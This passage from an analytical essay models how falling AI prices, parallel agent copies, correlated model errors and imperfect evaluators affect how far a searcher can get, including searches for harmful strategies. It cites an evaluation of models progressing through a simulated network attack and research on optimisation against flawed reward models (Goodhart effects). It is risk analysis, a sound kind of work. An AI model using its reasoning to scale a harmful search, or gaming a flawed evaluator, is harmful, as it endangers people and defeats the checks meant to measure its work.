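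Developers achieve such savings partly by *distillation*, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, and partly by training models to reason more briefly. Epoch AI expects that the fall in prices may slow, because there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent. Distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured price of an ability may fall faster than the price of using it on a new problem, such as a search for new strategies.

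The supply of chips limits how far all searchers combined can expand their searches. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, well below Roodman's 13-fold fall in price. This limit matters little to a single searcher, who needs only a tiny share of that capacity.

### What more spending buys

Folkerts and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how far seven models got through a simulated 32-step network attack with different amounts of computing. In results published in March 2026, they reported that progress rose with the logarithm of the computing used. Using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million increased progress by up to 59%, and they saw no plateau.

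On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of steps. A model that completed 10 steps with 10 million tokens and gained the full 59% would complete about 16 with 100 million and, if the curve continued, about 22 with a billion. When prices fall 13-fold per year, a fixed budget buys ten times as many tokens after about eleven months. Newer models have since completed the whole simulated attack. The extra tokens in this test extended a single attempt rather than adding separate ones, so the result shows how far a model gets by persisting with one strategy, not how good the best of many strategies would be.

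Comparing agents with people on the same budget is another way to judge what spending achieves. An agent's *expenditure horizon* on a problem is the budget up to which it does at least as well as a human would with the same money. Agents tend to improve quickly at first and then level off, while people improve more steadily, so people overtake them once the budget is large enough.

In July 2026, evaluators estimated this horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contributors had already reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The evaluators concluded that a further 1% reduction took a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. They based this on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. They then gave six AI models a budget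 of up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments. The table shows the two best models' horizons under different assumptions about the human cost.

| Model | Confirmed speedup | Horizon if 1% costs a human $1,000 | If $2,500 | If $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, produced no improvement that held up in a repeat test. The horizons are rough, since changing the assumed human cost tenfold changes them more than 50-fold. They also come from one heavily optimised problem, and Woolf's timeline shows that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models by the end of July. The comparison between models is still useful, because a model that produced no confirmed improvement would have been no more useful at a hundredth of the price.

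The erosion argument also depends on which costs fall. Experiments on rented processors made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and the models' own tokens made up the rest. If experiments are 80% of the cost of a draw, making the tokens free lowers that cost by only a fifth. With exponential options, this raises the stopping point by about 0.2 times the value of an average option, compared with 2.6 times for a 13-fold fall in the whole cost. The evaluators thought their set-up wasted a lot of money on experiments, but didn't expect a more efficient one to raise the final speedup by much. The agents mostly adjusted existing settings, which could yield only limited gains.

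### Combinations and thin tails

When the tail is thin, a searcher needs an enormous number of draws to find an extreme option. Combining known ingredients can supply that many. Jones proves a theorem that gives the likely value of the best option, whatever distribution the options come from.

Let S(z) be the share of all options that are better than z, and let Z be the best of K independent draws. Z lies outside the top m/K of options only if every one of the K draws does. The probability of that is (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. For any continuous distribution, therefore,

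P(K × S(Z) ≥ m) → e^(−m)

After a million draws, for example, the best one has a 95% chance of being in the top three millionths of all options, since e^(−3) is about 5%. On average, the share of options better than the best draw is about 1/K, so the best draw's typical value is the z that solves S(z) = 1/K. This gives the growth rates mentioned earlier, ln K for exponential options and √K for Pareto ones.

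If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes. When recipe values are exponentially distributed, the best recipe is typically worth N × ln 2, or about 0.69 per ingredient. The table also shows the cost of examining every recipe if each took as much computing as one of Luna's science questions, which cost 0.04 cents each.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Typical best, exponential | Typical best, Pareto | Cost of examining all of them |
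|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 14 | 1,000 | $420 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 21 | 33,000 | $430,000 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 28 | 1 million | $440 million |

If outcomes are exponentially distributed, doubling the ingredients from 20 to 40 doubles the best outcome, from about 14 to about 28 times the average. Combining ingredients can therefore offset a thin tail. Jones uses this to show that an economy can keep growing exponentially without a Pareto distribution of ideas, as long as the number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have examined grows exponentially. With an even thinner tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x²), doubling the ingredients multiplies the best outcome by only about 1.4.

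These gains come only from recipes that somebody has evaluated. Jones credits Weitzman with the point that there are so many potential combinations that our ability to process them limits growth. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so if the price falls 13-fold per year, the same budget covers fewer than four more ingredients each year. At that rate, it would take more than five years before examining every possible recipe from 40 ingredients cost as little as examining every one from 20 does now.

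A rational searcher would often leave most of the recipes unexamined. At a cost of 0.0001 per draw, someone with exponential options stops at the first one worth at least 9.2, after about 10,000 draws, so a trillion recipes are almost no better than a million. More recipes help only someone who would otherwise run out, which in the exponential case happens only if each draw costs about a millionth of the average option's value or less. In the Pareto case, the same searcher continues until an option is worth at least 10,000. A million recipes will rarely include one that good, but a trillion will include thousands, so combination adds most where the tail is already heavy.

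Jones's model treats each recipe as an independent draw. Real recipes share ingredients, so one bad result may rule out many other recipes. A searcher who can use this needs far fewer evaluations than the table implies. The mathematicians who found the shortest walking route between the Korean bars similarly ruled out vast numbers of routes at once.

Jones also looks for evidence of which kind of tail the distribution of real inventions has. If ideas come from a Pareto distribution, each success is a large improvement, and a constant number of successes per year is enough for steady growth. If the tail is thin, successes are small and their number has to keep rising. The numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which fits the thin-tailed account. I find this suggestive but weak, since people also have career and legal reasons to publish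 and patent more. This evidence also covers inventions across the whole economy and may not apply to harmful strategies.

### Cheaper proposals and better ones

AI can extend a search by making each proposal cheaper or better. In the earlier example with exponential options, making draws a hundred times cheaper raised the stopping point from 4.6 to 9.2. Doubling the value of every option while keeping the original cost per draw raises it to 2 × ln(2/0.01), or 10.6.

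The next table makes the same comparison for all three distributions and gives the price cut that would have the same effect as doubling the value of every option.

| Distribution | Stopping point at first | Draws 100 times cheaper | Options twice as good | Price cut that matches the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.80 | None is large enough |
| Exponential | 4.6 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 400-fold |
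| Pareto | 100 | 10,000 | 400 | 4-fold |

If options are uniformly distributed, doubling the quality of every option raises the best possible value, which no price cut can do. If they are exponentially distributed, a 400-fold price cut matches the doubling, but prices falling 13-fold per year would take more than two years to drop that far. Price cuts help more with Pareto-distributed options, because the searcher can find something far better just by drawing more often. About six and a half months of falling prices would then achieve as much as the doubling.

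In the exponential case, a searcher whose options are twice as good reaches 10.6 after about 200 draws on average, while one who relies on the 400-fold price cut needs about 40,000. If each draw also takes time or risks exposure, the searcher with better options has a large advantage.

A model can produce better proposals on average without producing better extreme ones. Suppose the values of the options are exponentially distributed, and the model learns to avoid the worse half but draws from the better half as before. The average rises by 69%, but the stopping point rises only from 4.6 to 5.3. The improvement saves the searcher from examining options it would have rejected, which raises the stopping point as much as halving the price would. A higher average score is therefore poor evidence that a model has become better at finding exceptional strategies.

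Real progress seems to include both kinds of improvement. Falling prices for a fixed score mostly reflect the kind that lowers cost. But Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has enabled models to do tasks that earlier ones could not do however much computing they used when run. In the speedrun, too, newer models found real improvements where older ones found none.

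Better models are expensive to create, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold per year. The developer pays this cost once and spreads it over all its customers, so each searcher gets better proposals while paying at most a tiny part of it.

*Efficiency* in this sense can depend on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed 2,700-fold of it, and only about 2.6-fold is independent of scale. If that is right, developers with the largest budgets have gained much more from better algorithms than people who train small models for themselves.

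### Whether rising agent costs restore the limit

A defender of the limit argument could reply that the best agents are getting more expensive, so search costs will still stop a searcher well short of the maximum. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) gives the most direct support for this reply. Ord starts from the *time horizon* used by the evaluator METR, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that an agent completes half the time. Dividing the agent's cost for such a task by this length gives its hourly cost.

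Ord read these costs off a METR chart of performance against spending. At their cheapest, agents cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. But they cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350. Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but notes that the chart covers few models and that some of the OpenAI prices are METR's estimates.

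*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replies that agents use more compute partly because they do larger jobs. A task that takes a person eight hours costs more than a one-hour task, whether a person or an AI does it. Rising costs make agents less useful only if they rise relative to what a human would cost for the same work. Redwood suspected that this ratio had mostly stayed level during 2025, though it thought that some advances, such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably relied on spending more relative to human cost. The paper's graphs use invented data to illustrate the distinction, so they aren't evidence that the ratio stayed level.

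METR's data on individual runs support the reply. When recent leading models succeeded at tasks close to their time horizons, they typically cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. Limiting an agent's spending to 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth of time horizons.

Ord's figures are higher because the chart sets one spending limit for every task, and that limit has to be high enough to cover successes on tasks much longer than the time horizon. Dividing it by the shorter horizon overstates the hourly cost. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29. The lower figures are also biased, since agents may succeed mainly at the cheaper tasks of any given length. This makes the exact share doubtful but is less of a problem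 for the trend, which does not rise even when failed runs are included.

How long a searcher keeps looking depends on the cost of a draw relative to the value of what it might find. If both rise tenfold, the searcher makes as many draws as before and stops at an outcome ten times as large. The stopping point can rise even if costs rise faster than value. With exponentially distributed options and an initial cost of 0.01 per draw, doubling the value of every option raises the stopping point unless the cost of a draw rises at least 20-fold. Rising costs per task therefore only weakly support the limit argument, unless the tasks bring the searcher little extra value.

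A fixed budget is a stronger limit. Someone with $1,000 cannot buy a $3,000 attempt, however valuable the result might be. If the price falls five- to tenfold per year, the attempt costs $300 to $600 after one year, and the budget covers 8 to 33 attempts after two.

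## What many AI instances searching at once change

Cheaper computing makes more draws worthwhile, but each draw still takes time. If option values are exponentially distributed and each draw costs 0.0001, a rational searcher makes about 10,000 draws, which takes more than a year at one per hour. A hundred *parallel instances*, copies of an AI system that search at the same time, can make that many draws in about four days. They use as much computing in total as a single copy would, so the draws cost the same.

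Copies help most when a deadline or the drawbacks of waiting would have ended the search. Suppose each draw takes an hour, the searcher has one week, and the copies draw independently. The table shows the average best result.

| Distribution | One copy (168 draws) | 100 copies (16,800 draws) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.994 | 0.9999 |
| Exponential | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| Pareto | 23 | 230 |

Without a deadline, the exponential searcher would reach 10.2 on average. In a week, one copy gets little more than halfway there, while a hundred copies reach it. If each draw cost 0.01 instead, the searcher would need only 100 draws on average, and a single copy would finish within the week about four times in five, so extra copies would add little.

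As draws get cheaper, time limits a search more than money does. If the price of a draw falls 13-fold in a year, as Roodman estimates for AI computing, a rational searcher makes 13 times as many draws when option values are exponentially distributed and 169 times as many when they are Pareto distributed. A single copy would take 13 or 169 times as long to finish.

### The price of not waiting

A searcher who makes all the draws at once can't stop after an early success. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, work out how many draws this wastes when the searcher measures results by percentile. The best of N simultaneous draws averages N/(N + 1), which is 1/(N + 1) short of the top. Someone who draws one at a time and accepts the first option in the top fraction p will, on average, make 1/p draws and end up p/2 short of the top. The two shortfalls are equal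 when 1/p = (N + 1)/2. A batch of 100 therefore uses about twice as many draws as a one-at-a-time search of the same quality, but it takes one round of waiting instead of about 50.

Draws made after a first success are less wasteful when the searcher cares how large the success is and outcomes have a heavy tail, because a later draw may still turn up something much better.

| What the searcher measures | Average best of 100 simultaneous draws | Average draws for the same result, one at a time |
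|---|---|---|
| Percentile, any distribution | 99.0% | 50.5 |
| Value, exponential | 5.2 | 66 |
| Value, Pareto | 17.7 | 79 |

Most searchers can choose something in between, such as a few large rounds. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) extends Weitzman's model to cover this. Each batch has a set-up cost on top of the cost of its draws, and the searcher sees all the results from a batch together. The set-up cost can stand for the wait or the work of preparing a round of experiments. If the set-up cost is zero, batching gains nothing, because the searcher could make the same draws one at a time and ignore the results until the last draw.

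When the searcher can repeat draws, such as by asking the same model for more answers, the best rule resembles Weitzman's. Each possible batch has a reservation value that reflects the set-up cost. The searcher repeats the batch with the highest reservation value until a result exceeds that value. The next table applies this rule to options with exponentially distributed values, at a cost of 0.01 per draw.

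| Set-up cost per batch | Average outcome, one at a time | Best batch size | Average number of batches | Average outcome with that batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 1 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 52 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| 1 | not worth starting | 98 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

A searcher that checks options one at a time settles for 3.2 when the set-up cost is 0.1, and doesn't search at all when it is 1. If it checks them in batches, the average outcome hardly falls in either case. A searcher that can run many copies therefore avoids most of the limit that delay would impose.

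Batches can also make it worthwhile to examine options that would not be worth examining alone. In one of Dughmi and colleagues' examples, each batch costs 10 to set up and each box costs 1 to open. Box A has a 10% chance of holding 100 and is otherwise empty, while box B always holds 9. Opening A alone loses 1 on average, and opening B alone loses 2. Opening both together costs 12 and yields 18.1 on average, because the searcher can take the 9 from B when A is empty. But good combinations can be very hard to find. Dughmi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any search is worth starting is NP-hard if the permitted batch size can vary.

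Jacobson and colleagues study a searcher who doesn't know in advance how long a batch will take. Their algorithm asks a language model for one batch of answers, times it, and then decides whether to ask for a second. If the best answer so far beats a fraction u of the model's answers, a second batch of N answers improves that fraction on average by

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

For u = 0.95 and N = 20, the expected gain from a second batch is about 1.9 percentage points. Suppose we subtract 0.6 points for producing 20 answers and 0.2 for each second of waiting. The second batch is worthwhile only if it takes less than about six seconds. The algorithm predicts the wait from the first batch, so it accepts a lower standard when replies are slow.

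The researchers tested the algorithm in simulations on 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. They compared it with drawing 40 answers at once, penalizing both the number of answers and the time spent waiting. With no penalty for waiting, the algorithm reached the same quality with about 10% fewer answers. When each second of waiting counted as much as 100 answers and larger batches took proportionally longer, it saved 28%, compared with 10% for a version that ignored the first batch's speed.

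When a large batch took no longer than a small one and waiting was just as costly, the algorithm saved nothing. Even a version given each answer's rank among all the model's answers saved only 0.1%. Someone in a hurry with enough machines does best to run one large batch, and a stopping rule hardly helps. The cost per draw still limits how large that batch should be.

### Why copies are worth less than their number

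So far the copies have drawn independently, but copies of one model share their training, so they tend to have the same good ideas and the same blind spots. A standard way to model this, which *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) applies to AI agents built from one base model, gives every pair of agents the same correlation ρ. Each draw then has a shared part and a part of its own:

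draw = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

Suppose the part that all copies share and the part in which they differ both follow a normal distribution. The best of 10,000 independent draws is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best of 10,000 copies improves only the part in which they differ, so the average gain shrinks to 3.85 × √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between copies. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain is about 2.7 standard deviations, the same as from about 190 independent draws. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 1.2, the same as from five or six.

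The shared part also raises or lowers every copy's draw together. At a correlation of 0.5, the result varies more than twice as much from one search to the next as it does with independent draws. Launching more copies of the same model won't fix a bad shared part.

Language models often give similar answers to the same open-ended request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

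Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a poor comparison. Two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas, and 20 to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first looked. Nobody has yet measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary.

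Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. The rest contained dozens of rarer comparisons. For a searcher who keeps only the best draw, repeats only add to the search cost. If four draws in five repeat one idea and the rest all differ, each new idea costs five times as much as a draw. At a cost of 0.01 per draw, this lowers the stopping point from 4.6 to 3.0 with exponential options and from 100 to 20 with Pareto options.

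Searchers can reduce the repetition by giving copies different instructions. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would write, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, so varied instructions seem to spread copies more evenly over a model's existing ideas without adding many new ones.

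Models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Switching to more accurate models may therefore leave a searcher with less variety.

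Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers can solve a problem that all of them got wrong. The sample of 17 problems is small, and each model could have solved some of them with more attempts, but the result shows that pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole group fails.

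Some of this agreement comes from tasks that are hard for all instances. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of language models on the cooperative card game Hanabi. Differences in difficulty and accuracy alone would be expected to produce joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as if the errors were independent.

### Averaging answers and picking the best

The harm from correlated draws depends on how the searcher uses them. If the searcher averages them, N draws with correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + ρ(N − 1)) independent ones, and never to more than 1/ρ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this correlation on Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. Errors correlated at 0.906 between two draws from one model and at 0.591 between different models. Thirty copies of one model were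 therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and no number of different models would be equivalent to more than about 1.7.

For any single question, answers drawn from one model scattered independently around that model's typical answer, and the shared error was in the typical answer itself. Adding copies therefore gives a more precise estimate of the typical answer but doesn't correct the error. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar limit on the benefit of adding agents that share a base model and read the same evidence.

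Correlated errors also limit the gain from combining a few agents. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three AI agents to judge how real events had turned out. The agents' errors correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, and combining the agents raised accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with about nine if their errors had been independent.

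A searcher who can recognise a good answer gets much more from the same models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect evaluator choosing among their answers would have reached that score. The evaluator matters even more in a search for an exceptional strategy, because the best idea may well come from only one instance.

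None of these studies measured how closely the quality of different copies' strategies is correlated, which the calculation for 10,000 draws requires. Answers to exam questions and metaphors about time are only a rough guide to it. The evidence supports treating the copies as far fewer independent draws, but it doesn't support a particular number.

### When copies have to work together

In many tasks, some steps need the results of earlier ones, and adding copies of an AI can't speed those steps up. If a tenth of a job has to happen in order and the rest divides perfectly, 100 copies finish it about nine times as fast as one, and no number of copies can do it more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Similarly, ten week-long experiments that must run in sequence take ten weeks, however many copies are available.

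Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether teams of AI agents beat a single agent with the same computing budget. They ran 260 combinations of model, task set and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In one design, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers. In the others, a lead agent assigned and checked the work, the agents debated, or both.

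| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |

On financial analysis, the team with a lead agent did 80.8% better than a single agent, because its members could study news, company filings and business operations separately. In Minecraft planning, every team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make one object, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary. Averaged over all the tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

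Coordination overhead in teams ranged from 58% for separate agents to 515% for the most complex design, which the paper equates with using 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance. Teams also duplicated work, scoring between 0.41 and 0.50 on the paper's 0-to-1 measure. Using a team tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, since there was less left to gain.

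The study found that separate agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a lead agent, which suggests that checking helps. These figures estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work errors caused. The rate of failed tasks rose only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold, and error amplification did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

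These results are also weaker evidence against parallel search than they may seem. The experiment joined the separate agents' answers without comparing them, so it did not test keeping the best one. Teams had at most four agents, and Kim, Gu and colleagues gave each team no more computing than a single agent. Someone short of time would add copies and pay for the extra computing, accepting some waste in return for speed.

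Larger teams also show diminishing returns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications. Tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. The best number of agents could be far higher for a search that is easier to split into separate parts.

### The Navier–Stokes run

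In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents worked autonomously under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians and ran on a model unavailable to the public.

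Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's account of the run. The agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first one started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and to verify it.

If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they did about 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent a century. Each agent wrote about 13 million tokens and sent a message roughly every 20 minutes, or about once for every 48,000 tokens it wrote. This suggests that the agents worked separately for long stretches, although they were not making 10,000 independent draws.

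The search was expensive despite its speed. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At the public price of GPT-6 Astra that Willison uses, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. Someone who wanted only the prize money would not have paid that, but OpenAI had other reasons to want the result. It had also set agents to work on the remaining open Millennium problems and a few others, which used another 170 billion tokens.

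OpenAI began the effort on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had already been solved. Delay matters in such a search because a proof that arrives after someone else's is worth much less to the company that paid for it. The rumours were also evidence that such problems were within reach, which made a long search look more worthwhile. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians also exchanged rumours about where the proof came from, and that OpenAI denied all allegations. Any hint about the method would have narrowed the search, so the dispute affects how much of the success to attribute to the agents.

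The run shows that a very large group of similar agents can complete an enormous search in a few days, even though their ideas are correlated and coordinating them takes work. We can't tell how many agents the problem needed, because OpenAI reported no comparison with a smaller group. The model's capability also matters. OpenAI described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and 10,000 copies of a weaker model might have found nothing.

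Several features of mathematics suited this approach. One correct proof was enough, so thousands of failed attempts did no harm beyond the resources they used. Agents could work on separate parts of an argument and reuse any step that held up. Lean could check the finished proof in less than a day, so OpenAI did not have to rely on the agents' agreement, which could have reflected shared errors. The search also needed no physical experiments. If each attempt had required a six-month drug trial, 10,000 agents could not have completed one in 88 hours.

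## Searching with imperfect feedback

OpenAI could rely on Lean to check whether a proof was correct. Most searchers have a weaker evaluator, such as a simulation, a small trial or a model's rating. The calculations so far mostly assumed that the searcher sees the true value of every draw. When the evaluator makes mistakes, the draw with the highest score is often not the best one, and searching longer helps less than it would with accurate scores.

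### Scores that are only roughly right

Suppose the true values of the options follow a bell curve, and so do the evaluator's errors. Let ρ be the correlation between score and true value. An option whose score is s standard deviations above the mean then has a true value that is, on average, only ρ × s standard deviations above the mean. This gives a simple rule for a searcher who picks the top-scored draw:

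true gain = ρ × gain with a perfect evaluator

The table gives the average true gain in standard deviations.

| Draws | Perfect evaluator | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

When an evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 draws gains about 1.2 standard deviations, less than picking the best of ten with a perfect evaluator. Matching the perfect evaluator's result at a correlation of 0.3 would take about four million draws. With 10,000 draws, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 improves the result as much as increasing the number of draws to more than 80 trillion.

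*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports the accuracy of a real evaluator that scored AI-written fixes to real software. Given a correct and a wrong fix for the same task, the evaluator scored the correct one higher about 75% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 between score and correctness if half the fixes are correct. The figure was 79% when the two fixes could come from different tasks, because the evaluator also gave higher scores on easier tasks. That extra accuracy doesn't help a searcher who has only one task.

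### The optimiser's curse

The winner's score also overstates its worth. A draw can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator's error raised its score, and the top draw of 10,000 has usually benefited from both. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. It occurs even if the evaluator's errors average zero over all the draws.

If each score is the true value plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.3 means that the standard deviation of the errors is about 3.2 times that of the true values. The top score among 10,000 draws is then about 12.8 standard deviations of true value above the mean, but the true value of that option is only about 1.2 above the mean. Anyone who believes the score therefore expects a gain over the mean about eleven times larger than the one they will get.

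A searcher who knows the correlation can correct for this by multiplying each score's distance from the mean by ρ², here 0.09. If all the scores are equally reliable, the same draw still ranks highest, but the correction changes when the searcher should stop. The next table assumes a search cost of 0.01 per draw, in the same units.

| Searcher | Average draws | Average true gain | Gain minus search cost |
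|---|---|---|---|
| Has a perfect evaluator | 38 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Correlation 0.3, corrects the scores | 13 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Correlation 0.3, believes the scores | about 110 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

A poor evaluator makes a rational searcher stop sooner, because another draw is less likely to bring a real improvement. A credulous searcher mistakes a wide spread of scores for a wide spread in the options' quality, and searches so long that the search loses money overall. It still ends up with a slightly better option than the rational searcher. Someone who overrates their evaluator may therefore cause a more extreme outcome than someone who understands it.

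### When a few errors are enormous

Bell-curve errors reduce the gain from searching but never eliminate it. Heavy-tailed errors can. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write a score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They prove that if X has a heavy tail, V has a sufficiently lighter one, and the two are independent, then

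E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

In words, if the searcher demands a high enough score, the accepted options are no better on average than a blind pick. Kwa and colleagues note that this could describe a satisficer that picks randomly among acceptable actions. If instead the error's tail is thinner than any exponential tail and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the required score rises.

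The next table shows both cases for options whose true values are exponentially distributed with mean 1. The heavy-tailed errors follow the Pareto distribution used earlier, and the light-tailed ones follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Lowest acceptable score | Average true value, Pareto errors | Average true value, bell-curve errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
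| 10 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 20.0 |

With Pareto errors, a searcher who raises the standard from 5 to 20 ends up with a worse option, even if drawing is free. About one draw in 360 scores at least 20, but almost all of these draws have ordinary true values and huge errors. With bell-curve errors, a score of 20 nearly always reflects a high true value, but only about one draw in 300 million reaches it.

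This protection is weakest where the largest outcomes are possible. If true values and errors both follow the same Pareto distribution, about half of the very highest scores belong to options that really are that good. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent mathematical work that supports this. Across the distributions studied, pursuing a high score stays useful when true values have a heavier tail than errors. As the errors' tail becomes relatively heavier, pursuing a high score becomes useless and then, in some cases, harmful.

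It is hard to establish which tail is heavier in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. One model's scores looked light-tailed on random text. The other's looked light-tailed on text written by a language model but were ambiguous on random text. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, although the researchers doubt that the errors are independent of true quality, an assumption that some of their theorems require. Maier and colleagues consider heavy-tailed errors a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a score leaves out many things that can go wrong. They base this on argument rather than measurement, and they think nobody can measure the relevant tail in advance.

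### Tests that pass wrong answers

Many evaluators, like the tests programmers run on new code, only pass or fail a draw. Suppose 1% of draws work, and a test passes all of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 draws, 100 work and pass the test, and 495 pass without working. So only about 17% of the draws that pass (100 of 595) work.

More draws don't change this share. Iyengar gives the probability that a searcher who makes N draws, and picks at random among those that pass, ends up with one that works:

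(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a, the chance that a draw both works and passes, is 0.01, and s, the chance that it passes whether or not it works, is 0.0595. As N grows, the result approaches a/s.

| Draws | Chance that at least one works | Chance that the chosen one works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 50 | 39% | 16% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 17% |

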